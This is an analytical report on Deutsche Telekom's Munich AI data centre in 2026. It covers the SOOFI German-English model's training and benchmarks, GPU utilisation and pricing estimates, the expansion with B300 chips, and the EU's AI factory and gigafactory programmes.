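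Almost no small or medium-sized manufacturers are publicly known to use the data centre. The EU counts a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover. Siemens, Daimler Truck and Currenta are far larger. Deutsche Telekom's media kit lists EDAG, an engineering company that works mainly for carmakers, under the heading "Sovereignty for the SMEs", although EDAG employs several thousand people. Wandelbots and Noxtua are much smaller, but they are software companies that sell AI. Telekom has not yet named an ordinary small factory that rents chips in Munich.

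The price of computing is unlikely to keep such factories away. For example, a pump maker with 80 employees might need ten flow simulations a year, each using eight GPUs for three hours. At an assumed price of €4 per GPU-hour, the 240 GPU-hours would cost €960. A licence for the simulation program can cost far more, and so can an engineer who knows how to divide a pump into cells and recognise a wrong result.

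Abolhassan's remark that mid-sized companies need advice is important for this reason. Bernhard reports that Abolhassan said Telekom wanted to guide such customers, and that 40 ready-made AI models were available in the data centre. A general model still lacks information about a particular pump, so somebody has to collect the company's data, adapt the model and test it.

Small manufacturers are more likely to use the data centre through other companies' services than to rent from Telekom directly. The pump maker might run Simcenter as a service from Siemens, program its one robot with Wandelbots' software and answer a tender that SupplyOn's agents then evaluate. Neike may have had this in mind when he said at the opening that small and medium-sized firms benefit too. Telekom wouldn't list these firms as customers, and neither Siemens nor SupplyOn has published how many there are.

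## 2026: training the open language model SOOFI

SOOFI is the only Munich customer whose share of the GPUs is publicly known. Deutsche Telekom announced in November 2025 that it would reserve about 130 DGX B200 servers, with over 1,000 GPUs in total, for the project from March 2026. That is about a tenth of the data centre's GPUs.

SOOFI stands for Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models. A foundation model is a general model that other developers adapt to particular tasks. Seven German research institutions and two start-ups, Ellamind and Merantix Momentum, are building one, coordinated by the German AI Association. The institutions are two Fraunhofer institutes, the research centre DFKI and universities in Berlin, Darmstadt, Hanover and Würzburg. According to TU Darmstadt's *AI for Europe* (2026), the federal economics ministry funded the project with €20 million until July 2026.

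L3S Research Center's *SOOFI Launches* describes the original goal as an open model with around 100 billion parameters that met European values and legal requirements. Companies would then adapt it to their own industries. The consortium also planned a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. According to TeckNexus' *Deutsche Telekom Industrial AI Cloud wins SOOFI contract*, the focus is on European languages and industrial requirements.

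Leibniz University Hannover, one of the seven institutions, bought the computing power for the whole group. TeckNexus describes the university's contract with T-Systems as "multi-million-euro". The exact price, the end date and any losing bidders do not appear to be public. The university could have applied for time on JUPITER, but it would have had to share that machine with many other research groups, which is harder to plan around than having a thousand chips reserved for one project.

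### From web pages to a finished model

The consortium presented its first model, Soofi S, in June 2026. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how they made it.

The team first assembled the training data. Most of it comes from collections of web pages, program code and mathematics that Nvidia has published, already sorted by quality. The team used the best pages several times and left out the mediocre ones. Good German text was scarce, so in the first phase the team repeated the best tenth of one German web collection more than eight times and added machine translations of English pages. It also licensed 193 million articles from 916 German newspaper and trade-press archives. German still makes up only about 9% of all the text, and most of the rest is English or code.

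The next step, pretraining, is by far the largest. The model estimates the probability of each possible next token in a text. If the text continues "the pump failed because the seal was *worn*" and the model gave "worn" a probability of 2%, the training program slightly adjusts all the parameters involved to raise that estimate. Soofi S went through about a million such adjustments, each based on 25 million tokens. The first 20 trillion tokens were a broad mixture. For the next 6.6 trillion, the team used only its best material, doubled the share of German, and gradually reduced the size of the adjustments. A short final phase used documents of up to a million tokens.

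A pretrained model only continues text. It may well follow a question with more questions, because questions often appear in lists on the web. Developers therefore tune it on examples of good answers, and often also train it on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi announces model for industrial AI in Europe* lists this tuning and the evaluation as the institute's part of the work. The consortium has made preview versions for dialogue and reasoning.

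Evaluation means giving the model standard tests and comparing its scores with those of other models. The settings of a test can distort the score. Soofi S first scored 9.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems because the test program cut off its answers before it reached a result. When Droste and colleagues allowed longer answers, it scored 79.4%.

The second, more embarrassing mistake was training the model on the actual exam questions of GPQA, a difficult science test. The team had added rephrased practice questions from 25 standard tests to the training data, and the GPQA questions were included because a file was mislabelled. Outsiders noticed this in the published data, and the team removed GPQA from its results and recalculated the averages for every model. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that project members see the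 incident as evidence that openness works. They have a point, since outsiders cannot check training data that a company keeps secret.

### The arithmetic of a training run

A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is 6 × parameters × tokens. Predicting a token takes two operations per parameter, as in inference, and calculating how each parameter should change takes about four more.

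For the model SOOFI originally planned, with 100 billion parameters and an assumed 10 trillion tokens of text, the calculation goes like this:

1. 6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion = 6 × 10^24 operations.
2. A B200 can do at most 2,250 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. If it achieves a quarter of that, 1,000 chips do about 5.6 × 10^17 a second.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10.7 million seconds, or 123 days.

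The Soofi S run seems to have achieved 25% efficiency, judging by its published chip time. Well-tuned training of simpler models can reach 40%, which would cut the time to 77 days. Even so, the project had its chips from March and its funding until July, so a single failed run could have used up the available time.

The calculation changes a lot for a mixture-of-experts model such as Soofi S, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Each of its expert layers contains 128 small networks. A router picks six of them for each token, and two more always run. Only 3.2 billion of the model's 31.6 billion parameters are active at a time, and only these count in the rule, but all 31.6 billion have to fit in memory.

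| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Days on 1,000 B200s at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion parameters, all active | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | 123 |
| 100 billion parameters, a tenth active | 10 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | 12 |
| The same with as much text as Soofi S | 10 billion | 27 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 | 33 |
| Soofi S | 3.2 billion | 27 trillion | 5.1 × 10^23 | 11 |

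A mixture-of-experts model of the planned size would therefore have fitted into the schedule, so a lack of chips does not explain why the first model is less than a third of that size. Droste and colleagues emphasise low running costs instead.

The actual run lasted from 24 March to 13 May 2026 and used 253,000 GPU-hours on up to 512 chips. *AI made in Germany* (Ermisch, 2026) gives up to 1,024 chips, but the figure of 512 comes from the team itself, which is the better source. Over the 50 days, the run used an average of about 210 chips around the clock, a fifth of the number that Telekom said it had set aside. The others were not necessarily idle, because the team also had to test data mixtures and tune the model.

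At an assumed €4 per GPU-hour, the run cost about €1 million. Reserving 1,040 chips from March to July at that price would cost about €15 million, three-quarters of the project's funding, so the university probably negotiated a discount or reserved them for a shorter time. At full load, including Telekom's figure for cooling, the run would have used about 540 megawatt-hours of electricity, roughly what 150 German households use in a year.

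Some critics said the team had used far too much text for so small a model. Under the Chinchilla rule, which Google DeepMind published in 2022, training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a given amount of computing power. Soofi S was trained on over 800 per parameter, or more than 8,000 per active parameter. Michael Fromm, one of the technical leads, replied that the rule does not apply to mixture-of-experts models, The Decoder reports. A simpler defence is that companies are supposed to run the model on their own servers, so it makes sense to use more computing power in training to reduce the amount needed for each use. The computing power used to train Soofi S could have trained a conventional model with about 65 billion parameters on 1.3 trillion tokens, in line with the rule. That model might have been better, but generating each word would have taken about 20 times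 as many calculations.

### What the consortium has released

Soofi S is not yet fully open, despite its name. The technical report and the list of training data are public, but in August 2026 the model itself was still in closed beta with selected partners. Soofi states on the model's download page that the current version "is not an open release" and promises a permissive licence for the final one. On 24 July, The Decoder reported that the versions for dialogue and reasoning would follow in the coming weeks. Six weeks later, Ermisch wrote that the consortium was still preparing the general release.

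The status of a larger model is less clear. The Decoder reported in July that one called Soofi L was already in training, but did not give its size. According to Ermisch, however, the consortium would focus on larger models if the project was continued. Bernhard said in November that SOOFI was being trained in Munich, which suggests that work on some model continued after the original funding period. Nobody has announced a finished model with 100 billion parameters.

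The focus on European languages has also narrowed. Soofi S is a German and English model with limited French, Italian and Spanish, so it offers little to Polish or Portuguese manufacturers.

Other countries and companies have moved faster. The Indian company Sarvam has released models with 30 and 105 billion parameters under an open licence, as CIOL reported. It trained them on chips from a government programme, also with Nvidia's technical support. In October 2026 the German company Aleph Alpha published Kolibri, a German-English model with 78 billion parameters, according to Retail-News' *Aleph Alpha veröffentlicht neues Open-Weight-Modell "Kolibri"* (2026). Its intended users, industry and regulated organisations, are much the same as SOOFI's.

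### How good is it?

Droste and colleagues gave 16 untuned models the same tests. The table shows eight of them. The English and German averages cover different tests, so they can't be compared with each other.

| Model | Origin | English average | German average | New programming problems | German competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | Alibaba, China | 81.3 | 87.6 | 32.4 | 76.5 |
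| **Soofi S** | Germany | 77.3 | 85.3 | 31.0 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google, US | 79.0 | 85.1 | 22.4 | 65.6 |
| Ministral 3 14B | Mistral, France | 77.8 | 84.3 | 27.0 | 55.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia, US | 76.7 | 80.7 | 38.1 | 58.1 |
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | 71.1 | 79.4 | 6.4 | 29.0 |
| EuroLLM 22B | EU-funded consortium | 68.9 | 76.7 | 10.7 | 28.4 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Allen Institute, US | 75.8 | 74.7 | 32.1 | 48.5 |

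This is a good result for a first model from a €20 million project. Soofi S clearly beats Apertus and EuroLLM, the two other publicly backed European models in the table. The comparison with Nemotron is the most informative, because Soofi S copies that model's design without changes. The difference of 4.6 points in German therefore comes mainly from the team's choice of training text, and the extra German did not lower the English average.

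Some of the other results are weaker than they look. Droste and colleagues say that Soofi S has the best programming average, but that average comes from two old and widely known tests. On newer problems, chosen so that models are less likely to have seen them in training, it falls behind Nemotron, Qwen and Olmo. The Decoder also reports that when Soofi S had to find the most frequent words in texts of more than 32,000 tokens, it got about 3% right, compared with at least 60% for Nemotron. The two were about equal on the other 12 long-document tasks, but a company that wants to search long technical manuals should test Soofi S on them first.

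The comparison also leaves out the largest open models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They need several expensive GPUs to run, while Soofi S fits on one. With 32 users, each with 40,000 tokens of text, a single B200 running Soofi S produced about 4,800 tokens a second, nine times as many as with Ministral.

### Is a public model worth the money?

Jörg Bienert, who manages the project for the German AI Association, argues that Germany is becoming dangerously dependent on foreign AI. His main example is from June 2026. According to Ermisch, companies outside the United States lost access overnight to Claude Fable 5, then the most powerful model from the American company Anthropic, because of a decision by a US authority.

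The example is a strong argument for open models but a weaker one for a German model. Nobody can switch off a copy of Qwen or Gemma that a company has downloaded to its own servers. Qwen also scores higher than Soofi S on a test of German proficiency, 94.0 to 88.8, with about the same number of active parameters. A machine builder in Stuttgart that only wants a model to read its service reports could tune Qwen today.

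Few German companies seem willing to do that. They hardly consider Chinese AI, according to manage it's *KI aus China?* (2026). One reason for caution is that the training data are secret, so users of a Chinese model can't tell what its developers censored. That hardly matters for service reports, but it does for a ministry that wants summaries of political documents. Without the Chinese models, Soofi S has much less competition. It performs as well as Gemma in German and is cheaper to run.

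SOOFI is harder to justify against private European competitors. Mistral and Aleph Alpha offer open models without it, and Telekom has bought a stake in Mistral. Public money is also going to EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM, which cover many more languages. According to the summary of *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026), five researchers whom the Science Media Center asked about Germany's cooperation with Nvidia thought Europe's best chance of catching up was in specific applications. On that view, the €20 million might have achieved more if the ministry had paid for factory data and for tuning existing models.

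The best argument for SOOFI is that companies can stop publishing their models. According to the Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026), Aleph Alpha has already agreed to build a joint transatlantic company with Cohere of Canada. Its new owners or partners may have other plans for its models. If open models became scarce, a country would need a documented recipe and people who had trained a model before. SOOFI has produced both for about 2% of the stated cost of the Munich data centre. This protection is limited because the recipe relies on Nvidia's design, data and chips, although Nvidia can't take back what it has already published. SOOFI will also quickly lose value if the team breaks up. Language models become outdated within months, so one round of funding makes sense mainly as the start of a longer programme, which the government had not publicly promised when Ermisch wrote in September.

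## From one-third use to sold out: demand, cost and the November 2026 expansion

Telekom hasn't published how many GPUs each customer rents, except for SOOFI, but its managers gave several figures for the whole data centre during 2026. Demand clearly rose, though it is harder to say by how much because the figures cover different chips and may mix bookings with actual use.

### From February to November

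At the opening on 4 February, Kühn said existing customers were using over a third of the capacity. On 13 May, Höttges told investors that the B200 chips, which are for large AI models, had sold out, while the RTX PROs, which suit graphics, simulation and smaller models, had reached about 40% use after three months. This breakdown comes from MarketBeat's *Deutsche Telekom Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026), a machine-written summary. TelecomTV's *DT CEO* (2026) quotes Höttges as saying the "Blackwell" chips were "fully utilised". Both types belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so he presumably meant only the B200s.

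In September, *Deutsche Telekom-Aktie* (2026), an article on the website FinanzNachrichten, reported that more than 60% of the whole data centre's capacity was in use. That month Höttges said only that most of the capacity was in use, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Medienbriefing Digitale Souveränität*. On 9 November Abolhassan said, "We are sold out."

| Date in 2026 | Reported figure | Chips it probably covers |
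|---|---|---|
| 4 February | Over a third | All 10,000, or only those already installed |
| 13 May | B200s sold out, RTX PROs about 40% | Each type separately |
| September | Over 60% | Both types together |
| 9 November | Sold out | Both types, or only the B200s |

dpa's report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung that the data centre was fully used "shortly after the start" doesn't fit the September figure. The agency may have applied to the whole site a claim that was true only of the B200s, which did sell out within about three months.

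Telekom seems to mean bookings when it talks about utilisation. MarketBeat and TelecomTV both reported what Höttges said about the same chips on the same day, but MarketBeat wrote "sold out" and TelecomTV wrote "fully utilised". Actual use can be far lower than bookings. SOOFI's main training run, for example, used on average only a fifth of the GPUs set aside for it.

The February figure is also ambiguous, because the computer rooms were far from complete at the opening, according to heise online. If only 5,000 GPUs were running then, a third of them would be about 1,700, and customers would have more than tripled their use by September. If Kühn meant a third of all 10,000, or about 3,300, their use less than doubled.

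The May and September figures suggest that B200s probably make up about a third of the chips Telekom bought, which is also roughly the most that the first stage's power supply could run at full load. If all the B200s were booked in May and customers had taken 40% of the RTX PROs, total use would have been 60% if a third of the chips were B200s, and 70% if half were. The higher total is hard to reconcile with the September figure of "more than 60%". Telekom could instead have installed more RTX PROs over the summer, which would have lowered the percentage without any customer leaving.

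To go from just over 60% to sold out in two months, the share would have had to grow by almost 20 percentage points a month, compared with about four a month between February and September. One or two big contracts could do that. But Abolhassan said on the same day that one of the two chip types was hard to sell, so he may have meant only that the B200s were sold out, as Höttges had in May.

### What Telekom is adding

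TelcoTitans' *DT mulls Munich AI Factory expansion as customers soak up capacity* reported that Höttges had been considering an expansion since the spring. Around the beginning of June, he announced at a conference run by the newspaper Handelsblatt that Telekom would expand from 10,000 to 20,000 Nvidia processors, according to osna.fm's *Telekom Doubles AI Server Power in Munich*. In September, Maximilian Ahrens, who heads Telekom's T-Digital unit, said there was "real demand" and that the company was "of course" continuing to expand (Deutsche Telekom (2026)).

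The announcement on 9 November therefore mostly confirmed an existing plan. Telekom will spend just under €250 million to install Nvidia's B300, the successor to the B200, to double the number of chips and to raise the site's power to 20 megawatts. Bernhard reports that the company did not say exactly how many chips it would add or when they would arrive. IT-Times nevertheless gave a total of 20,000 GPUs in its headline, *Deutsche Telekom verdoppelt Kapazitäten in Münchner KI-Fabrik auf 20.000 Nvidia-GPUs* (2026).

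The power supply makes a total of 20,000 chips doubtful. The site is going from 12 to 20 megawatts, and at Telekom's stated efficiency, about 6.7 of the extra eight megawatts would reach the computers. A B300 and its share of the server need roughly 1.8 kilowatts, about the same as a B200, so the extra power is enough for some 3,700 chips at full load. That would raise the total only to about 13,700, though it would slightly more than double the number of large AI chips if Telekom started with about 3,400 B200s.

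Schilling (2026), in *NVIDIA B300*, instead reports an expansion *by* 20 megawatts. By the same calculation, that would be enough for about 9,300 more chips, nearly doubling the total. But Bernhard and dpa both report an increase *to* 20 megawatts.

dpa also wrote that the data centre's "computing power" would rise to 20 megawatts. Megawatts measure how much electricity the site can draw, which says little about how fast it calculates. With 3,700 B300s, the site's electrical power would rise by two-thirds. Its theoretical speed would rise by about 115% at 4-bit precision, 75% at 8-bit and only 3% at 64-bit. Engineers who need 64-bit precision will therefore benefit mainly if AI customers move to the new chips and free some B200s.

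### Why a doubling costs a quarter as much

The first stage cost about €1 billion, and none of the companies has explained why the second is so much cheaper. The new floor is in the same building and can share its fibre-optic connections, the pipes to the Eisbach and T-Systems' cloud platform, so part of the reason must be that Telekom and Polarise don't have to pay for these again.

These savings aren't enough if Telekom is buying 10,000 B300s. The budget would then be €25,000 per chip, including the server, network and cooling. A server with eight B300s costs very roughly half a million dollars, or about €54,000 per chip, so the servers alone would cost more than twice the budget.

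With 3,700 chips, the budget is about €67,000 per chip. That would pay for the servers and leave around €50 million for networking, power and cooling. Telekom is therefore most likely doubling only the large AI chips, the type that sold out first. This is an inference from power and prices, and it contradicts osna.fm's report of what Höttges said. He may have been describing an earlier, larger plan.

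The same prices suggest that the chips in the first stage cost far less than €1 billion. About 3,400 B200s would cost around €180 million. The 6,600 RTX PROs, at perhaps €14,000 each including their share of a server, would add around €90 million. In that case, the two stages' chips cost roughly the same, and most of the first €1 billion went on the building, storage, software or several years of operation.

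Partners may also be paying some of the cost. Nvidia contributed about half of the original investment. If it again supplies the hardware in return for later payments or a share of the income, €250 million could be only Telekom's part. Polarise might pay to fit out the floor and recover the money through its fees. Either arrangement would let Telekom afford more chips, but the chips would still need electricity.

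### What an hour has to cost

Whether the expansion pays depends on how many hours customers pay for and at what price. The following calculation rests on assumptions, since Telekom has published neither its costs nor its contracts:

- The chips earn money for five years and are then worth nothing.
- The money tied up in them costs 7% a year.
- Rent, staff, software and repairs come to €6,000 per chip a year.
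- Electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A B300 uses about 2.2 kilowatts including cooling, or 32 cents' worth an hour.

If a chip costs €67,000, paying it off over five years at 7% takes about €16,300 a year, or €1.87 for every hour of the year. Rent, staff and other non-electricity costs add 68 cents an hour, making €2.55. If customers pay for only 60% of the hours, each paid hour has to bring in €4.25 to cover these costs, plus 32 cents for electricity, or about €4.60 in total.

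| Cost per chip | Price needed at 35% | At 60% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| €25,000 (expansion, if it adds 10,000 chips) | €4.30 | €2.60 | €1.80 |
| €67,000 (expansion, if it adds 3,700 chips) | €7.60 | €4.60 | €3.00 |
| €100,000 (first stage, if the full €1 billion has to be earned back) | €10.10 | €6.00 | €3.80 |

The percentages here are shares of hours paid for. Telekom earns as much from a booked chip that sits idle as from a busy one, and the idle chip uses less electricity, so "sold out" is the right measure for this purpose. It is a worse guide to future demand, because a customer who leaves half of its chips idle will probably book fewer next time.

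Specialist cloud companies advertised B200s for roughly €3.50 to €5 an hour around the start of 2026. Hyperscalers' list prices were higher, while large customers with long contracts usually pay less. At such prices, 3,700 new B300s would lose a lot of money at 35% utilisation, come close to breaking even at 60% and make a good profit at 95%. Electricity matters much less than utilisation. Doubling its price would raise the hourly price needed to break even at 95% utilisation only from €3.00 to about €3.30.

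The first stage looks weaker because the RTX PROs rent for much less. If the B200s bring in €4 an hour and the RTX PROs €1.50, the average is about €2.35, well below the €3.80 needed to earn back €1 billion even if nearly every hour is sold. If Telekom has to earn back only its own half, it needs about €2.40, so it would almost break even. Selling advice and software as well could make up the shortfall, which gives Telekom a good reason to want customers who need help.

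On these assumptions, a fully booked first stage would bring in just under €200 million a year. That would be tiny for Deutsche Telekom but about 5% of annual revenue at T-Systems, which took in €1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to TelecomTV. MarketBeat reports that Telekom's finance chief, Christian Illek, expected T-Systems' profits to grow more slowly in 2026 because of its investment in sovereign cloud and AI.

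### Why falling prices matter

The table keeps the rental price constant for five years, which is optimistic. When a faster chip appears, customers can get the same work done in fewer hours, so they will rent the old one only at a discount. In June 2025 Amazon cut the price of its servers with the older H100 chips by about 44%.

Suppose Telekom rents out a B300 for €4.50 in its first year and then has to lower the price by 20% a year. In the fifth year it gets €1.84, and the five-year average is about €3.03. That barely covers the €3.00 it needs at 95%, although the first year looked very profitable. If the chips are competitive for only three years, the price needed at 95% rises to about €4.10.

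Idle chips therefore cost Telekom the most in the early months. Customers had taken little more than a third of the first stage when it opened, and probably still hadn't booked many of the RTX PROs seven months later. Telekom can't sell those unused hours later. It can protect itself in the second stage by signing multi-year contracts before the chips arrive, though customers who expect prices to fall will want a discount for committing.

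The missing delivery date matters for the same reason. When dpa called the B300 Nvidia's newest generation, Nvidia had already announced its successor, Rubin, for the second half of 2026. If the B300s don't go into service until late 2027, Telekom will have to compete with Rubin from the start. But chips bought later may be cheaper, and Telekom now has a much better idea of which ones its customers want.

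### Which chips sell

Abolhassan described finding customers as the hard part of the business. He said in November that money, space and even electricity are available, but that everyone who offers them eventually asks, "Can you recoup the money, and can you find the utilisation?" He called finding customers sales work and said that Telekom's long experience with business customers helped.

He also said that possible contracts still under discussion would let him fill six or seven more floors "without problems". If each were the size of the November expansion, they would need about 50 megawatts. But some deals under discussion always fall through, and these companies may be talking to Telekom's competitors too. The claim also seems hard to reconcile with his remark that selling is the difficult part, unless nearly all of these customers want the same type of chip.

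According to Bernhard, Abolhassan said demand was mainly for the "Blackwell chips", while the other class of cards was harder to sell and needed more explanation. He presumably meant the B200s and the RTX PROs, respectively.

There are good reasons for the difference. A team that trains language models already knows it needs B200s, and can't easily run them in an office because a single server draws as much power as several kitchen ovens. An RTX PRO card fits into a powerful desktop computer and costs around €9,000, which would pay for 6,000 hours of rental at €1.50 an hour, or about 250 days of continuous use. An engineering department that uses a card every day may prefer to buy one, but renting makes more sense if it needs 50 for a week.

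This fits poorly with the name Industrial AI Cloud, because the RTX PROs are the chips for digital twins and robot training, two of the main industrial uses Telekom advertises. If they are left over, much of the demand may come from developers of AI models. But manufacturers also use B200s, for airflow simulations and for training their own models, so chip sales alone aren't enough to determine how much of the demand is industrial.

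At the Handelsblatt conference, Höttges was sceptical about demand from German language models because Germany has no company to rival OpenAI or Anthropic. He thought demand for much larger data centres could come only from the state or from industrial companies with their own production data. These customers tend to buy less capacity and take longer to decide. Telekom therefore has to win over many manufacturers and public authorities, whereas a US provider can fill a whole building with one contract from an AI developer.

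Sovereignty should help it do so, up to a point. In a Bitkom survey that Deutsche Telekom cites, 85% of companies said Germany was too dependent on American cloud providers. But only 37% would accept drawbacks, such as fewer functions, less convenience or higher costs, to use a cloud run solely in Germany with special protection against foreign access. Telekom can probably charge some customers a little extra, but it can't ignore its competitors' prices.

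### After the Tucherpark

Höttges said in November that the expansion will use up the space in the Tucherpark and that a third step is already being planned, but he didn't say where. It will presumably need another building, so Telekom may have to pay again for some of what it got more cheaply by adding a floor in Munich. Polarise's planned site in Amberg would be an obvious candidate, but neither company has announced this.

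A new site could also meet opposition from its neighbours. At the November event, Economy Minister Reiche warned against carelessly losing public acceptance for large new facilities. She pointed to the American midterm elections earlier that month, where data centres had become a major issue. dpa reports that many American towns and counties had imposed moratoriums or building conditions after residents of all political leanings protested against data centres' use of electricity and water. Reiche called such worries legitimate but didn't want them to turn into blanket rejection. Söder complained of a "culture of fear".

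The Munich data centre has had an easy start in this respect, because it is underground and took over a building that already housed computers. A hall on open land would be far more visible. Running at a constant 20 megawatts, the Munich centre would use as much electricity as nearly 50,000 German households. The Tucherpark has yet to receive the centre's waste heat, so neighbours of a new site would have good reason to ask for heating pipes to be laid before the servers are installed.

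## 2025 to December 2026: the EU's AI factories and gigafactories

The Industrial AI Cloud is not part of either EU programme for AI computing, the publicly funded AI Factories or the much larger gigafactories. Both still matter to Telekom, because the AI Factories give some of its potential customers free computing time, and a German gigafactory would be either Telekom's next big project or a large competitor.

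### Free computing for start-ups and researchers

EuroHPC oversees 19 AI Factories in 16 countries and puts the investment in the programme at €2.6 billion. That is less than €140 million per factory on average, about a seventh of the stated cost of the Munich data centre. There are also 13 "antennas", none of them in Germany. These are smaller centres that advise local firms and give them remote access to a supercomputer in another country.

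Researchers, public bodies and companies can all apply for time on the machines. Small and medium-sized firms and start-ups get free, tailored support, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). They can also apply for free computing time to develop AI, while large companies normally pay for commercial use.

One of Germany's two AI Factories is in Jülich and uses JUPITER, which cost about €500 million to build and run for its first years. The EU paid half, and the federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid the rest. At full speed JUPITER draws about 16 megawatts, more than the Munich data centre's initial 12 but less than its planned 20.

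EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) includes an index that converts AI chips into Nvidia H100s. It counts JUPITER as about 24,000 H100s, a B200 as 3.20 and an RTX PRO as 0.68. If between a third and a half of Munich's first 10,000 chips are B200s and the rest are RTX PROs, the site is equivalent to roughly 15,000 to 19,000 H100s, or two-thirds to four-fifths of JUPITER.

The second German AI Factory, HammerHAI, is led by Stuttgart's supercomputing centre and concentrates on engineering and manufacturing, the industries Telekom had in mind for Munich. A pump maker with 80 employees that wanted to train a small model on its old flow simulations might get both chips and advice free in Stuttgart, while in Munich it would pay for the chips and probably for the advice too.

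The two differ more once the model is finished. EuroHPC awards computing time by application and for a limited period. A manufacturer that needs output from its model every minute for years needs a paid provider bound by a contract. The pump maker could therefore develop its model in Stuttgart and then become a Telekom customer by running it in Munich.

### From 76 proposals to a tender

In February 2025, at an AI summit in Paris, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, sites with about 100,000 of the latest AI chips each. The Commission then asked which companies might want to build one, and by June it had 76 expressions of interest, for 60 sites in 16 countries. Von der Leyen later called the response "overwhelming", as quoted in Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). But an expression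 of interest cost little to submit and did not commit anyone to spending money on a site.

According to Handelsblatt, as cited in Knobloch's *Media report*, five companies in Germany were at first negotiating a joint application: SAP, Deutsche Telekom, Siemens, the web-hosting and cloud company Ionos, and the Schwarz Group, which owns Lidl and STACKIT. They couldn't agree on a proposal, according to heise online's *Billion-euro project for AI gigafactory of German tech companies failed for now*.

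Telekom, Ionos and Schwarz then planned competing bids, while SAP dropped out. Murray adds in *German firms to submit competing EU bids for AI gigafactory, newspaper reports* that the three could still join forces during the selection. On 20 June 2025, Ionos submitted an expression of interest with a new partner, the large Essen construction group Hochtief (IONOS, 2025). Jameson (2025) reported in *HOCHTIEF and IONOS submit EoI for building AI Gigafactory in Europe* that they planned to start with more than 50,000 GPUs and later expand to more than 100,000.

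The EU also had to change its law, because the European Commission considered the EuroHPC rules, which covered supercomputers and AI Factories, not fully suited to gigafactories. It did so in January 2026 by adopting Regulation (EU) 2026/150, which allowed support through either paying for part of the computing equipment at the start or promising to buy computing time of equivalent value later.

In a list of questions and answers from before the tender, EuroHPC JU still wanted bidders to choose between the two options, and planned to invite bids in February 2026 or later. The tender opened on 30 July and included only the purchase option.

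This matters to whoever finances the building. With €100 million at the start, a consortium can borrow €100 million less. If it instead gets €20 million a year for five years, starting 18 months after it signs the contract, it has to borrow the full amount and pay interest. At an interest rate of 7%, the public payments are worth only about €75 million on the day of signing. But the public side doesn't pay for a data centre that never opens.

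### How big is a gigafactory now?

EuroHPC wants up to seven gigafactories in two classes. Each is to grow in two phases, and the minimum sizes are in H100-equivalents:

| | Medium class | Large class |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum size, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum total size, second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Power for computing, second phase | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
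| EU money per site, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| Further EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The totals of 75,000 and 100,000 H100 equivalents are roughly three and four times JUPITER's size. Reaching them takes far fewer new chips, because a B300 counts as 3.02 H100s and its successor, Rubin, as 7.27. A large gigafactory therefore needs about 33,000 B300s or fewer than 14,000 Rubins.

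In February 2025 the plan was for 100,000 chips of the latest generation. A site using Rubins could now qualify for the large class with about a seventh as many. That is only about 40% more chips than in Munich's first stage, though each would be far faster. Such a site would be only about half as powerful as the xAI site in Memphis already was in March 2025.

If Telekom started with about 3,400 B200s and is adding some 3,700 B300s, the expanded Munich site will be equivalent to about 26,500 H100s, slightly above the lowest threshold, which is for the first phase of a medium gigafactory. It still couldn't qualify, because a bidder also has to show how it will reach 75,000, and the Tucherpark has neither the space nor the power for that.

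The power requirement seems to have been set for the older chips. It works out to 1.5 or 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, about what an H100 needs with its share of the server and cooling. At 2.2 kilowatts each, 33,000 B300s would draw 73 megawatts, half of what the large class requires. EuroHPC accepts a lower figure if the bidder can justify it.

For industrial customers, how EuroHPC calculates the index matters as much as the totals. A chip's speed at 8-bit precision makes up 37.5% of its score, 16-bit speed 35%, 4-bit speed 22.5% and 32-bit speed 5%. The formula also accounts for how fast the chip can read its memory. It leaves out 64-bit speed, which many crash simulations need, and the ray-tracing circuits that make RTX PROs useful for digital twins. A bidder who wants a high score will therefore buy chips for language models, and a carmaker might find some of its work easier to do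 in Munich, even with a gigafactory nearby.

### Where the €30 billion comes from

The EU's maximum contribution is simple to add up:

1. In the first phase, four medium sites get €100 million each and three large ones €200 million each. That makes €1 billion.
2. In the second phase, the medium sites get up to €400 million each and the large ones up to €800 million each. That makes another €4 billion.
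3. The member states involved have to at least match the EU's €5 billion, which brings public money to €10 billion.
4. The Commission expects at least €20 billion from private investors, for a total of €30 billion.

ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) gives the last two figures as they appeared in the announcement. Creatives Unite's *EU opens bidding for up to seven AI Gigafactories* notes that the €30 billion is an estimate of what the programme might attract and that the €10 billion is a maximum. The €30 billion also fits EuroHPC's estimate of at least €4 to 5 billion per gigafactory, or €28 to 35 billion for seven, which makes it closer to a construction budget than to promised funding.

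Only the first €1 billion of EU money is firm, as Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) also notes. Matching money from the member states would bring the total to €2 billion, less than 7% of the headline figure. In November 2026 some states still hadn't completed their budget procedures, so the member states' €1 billion was not fully secure.

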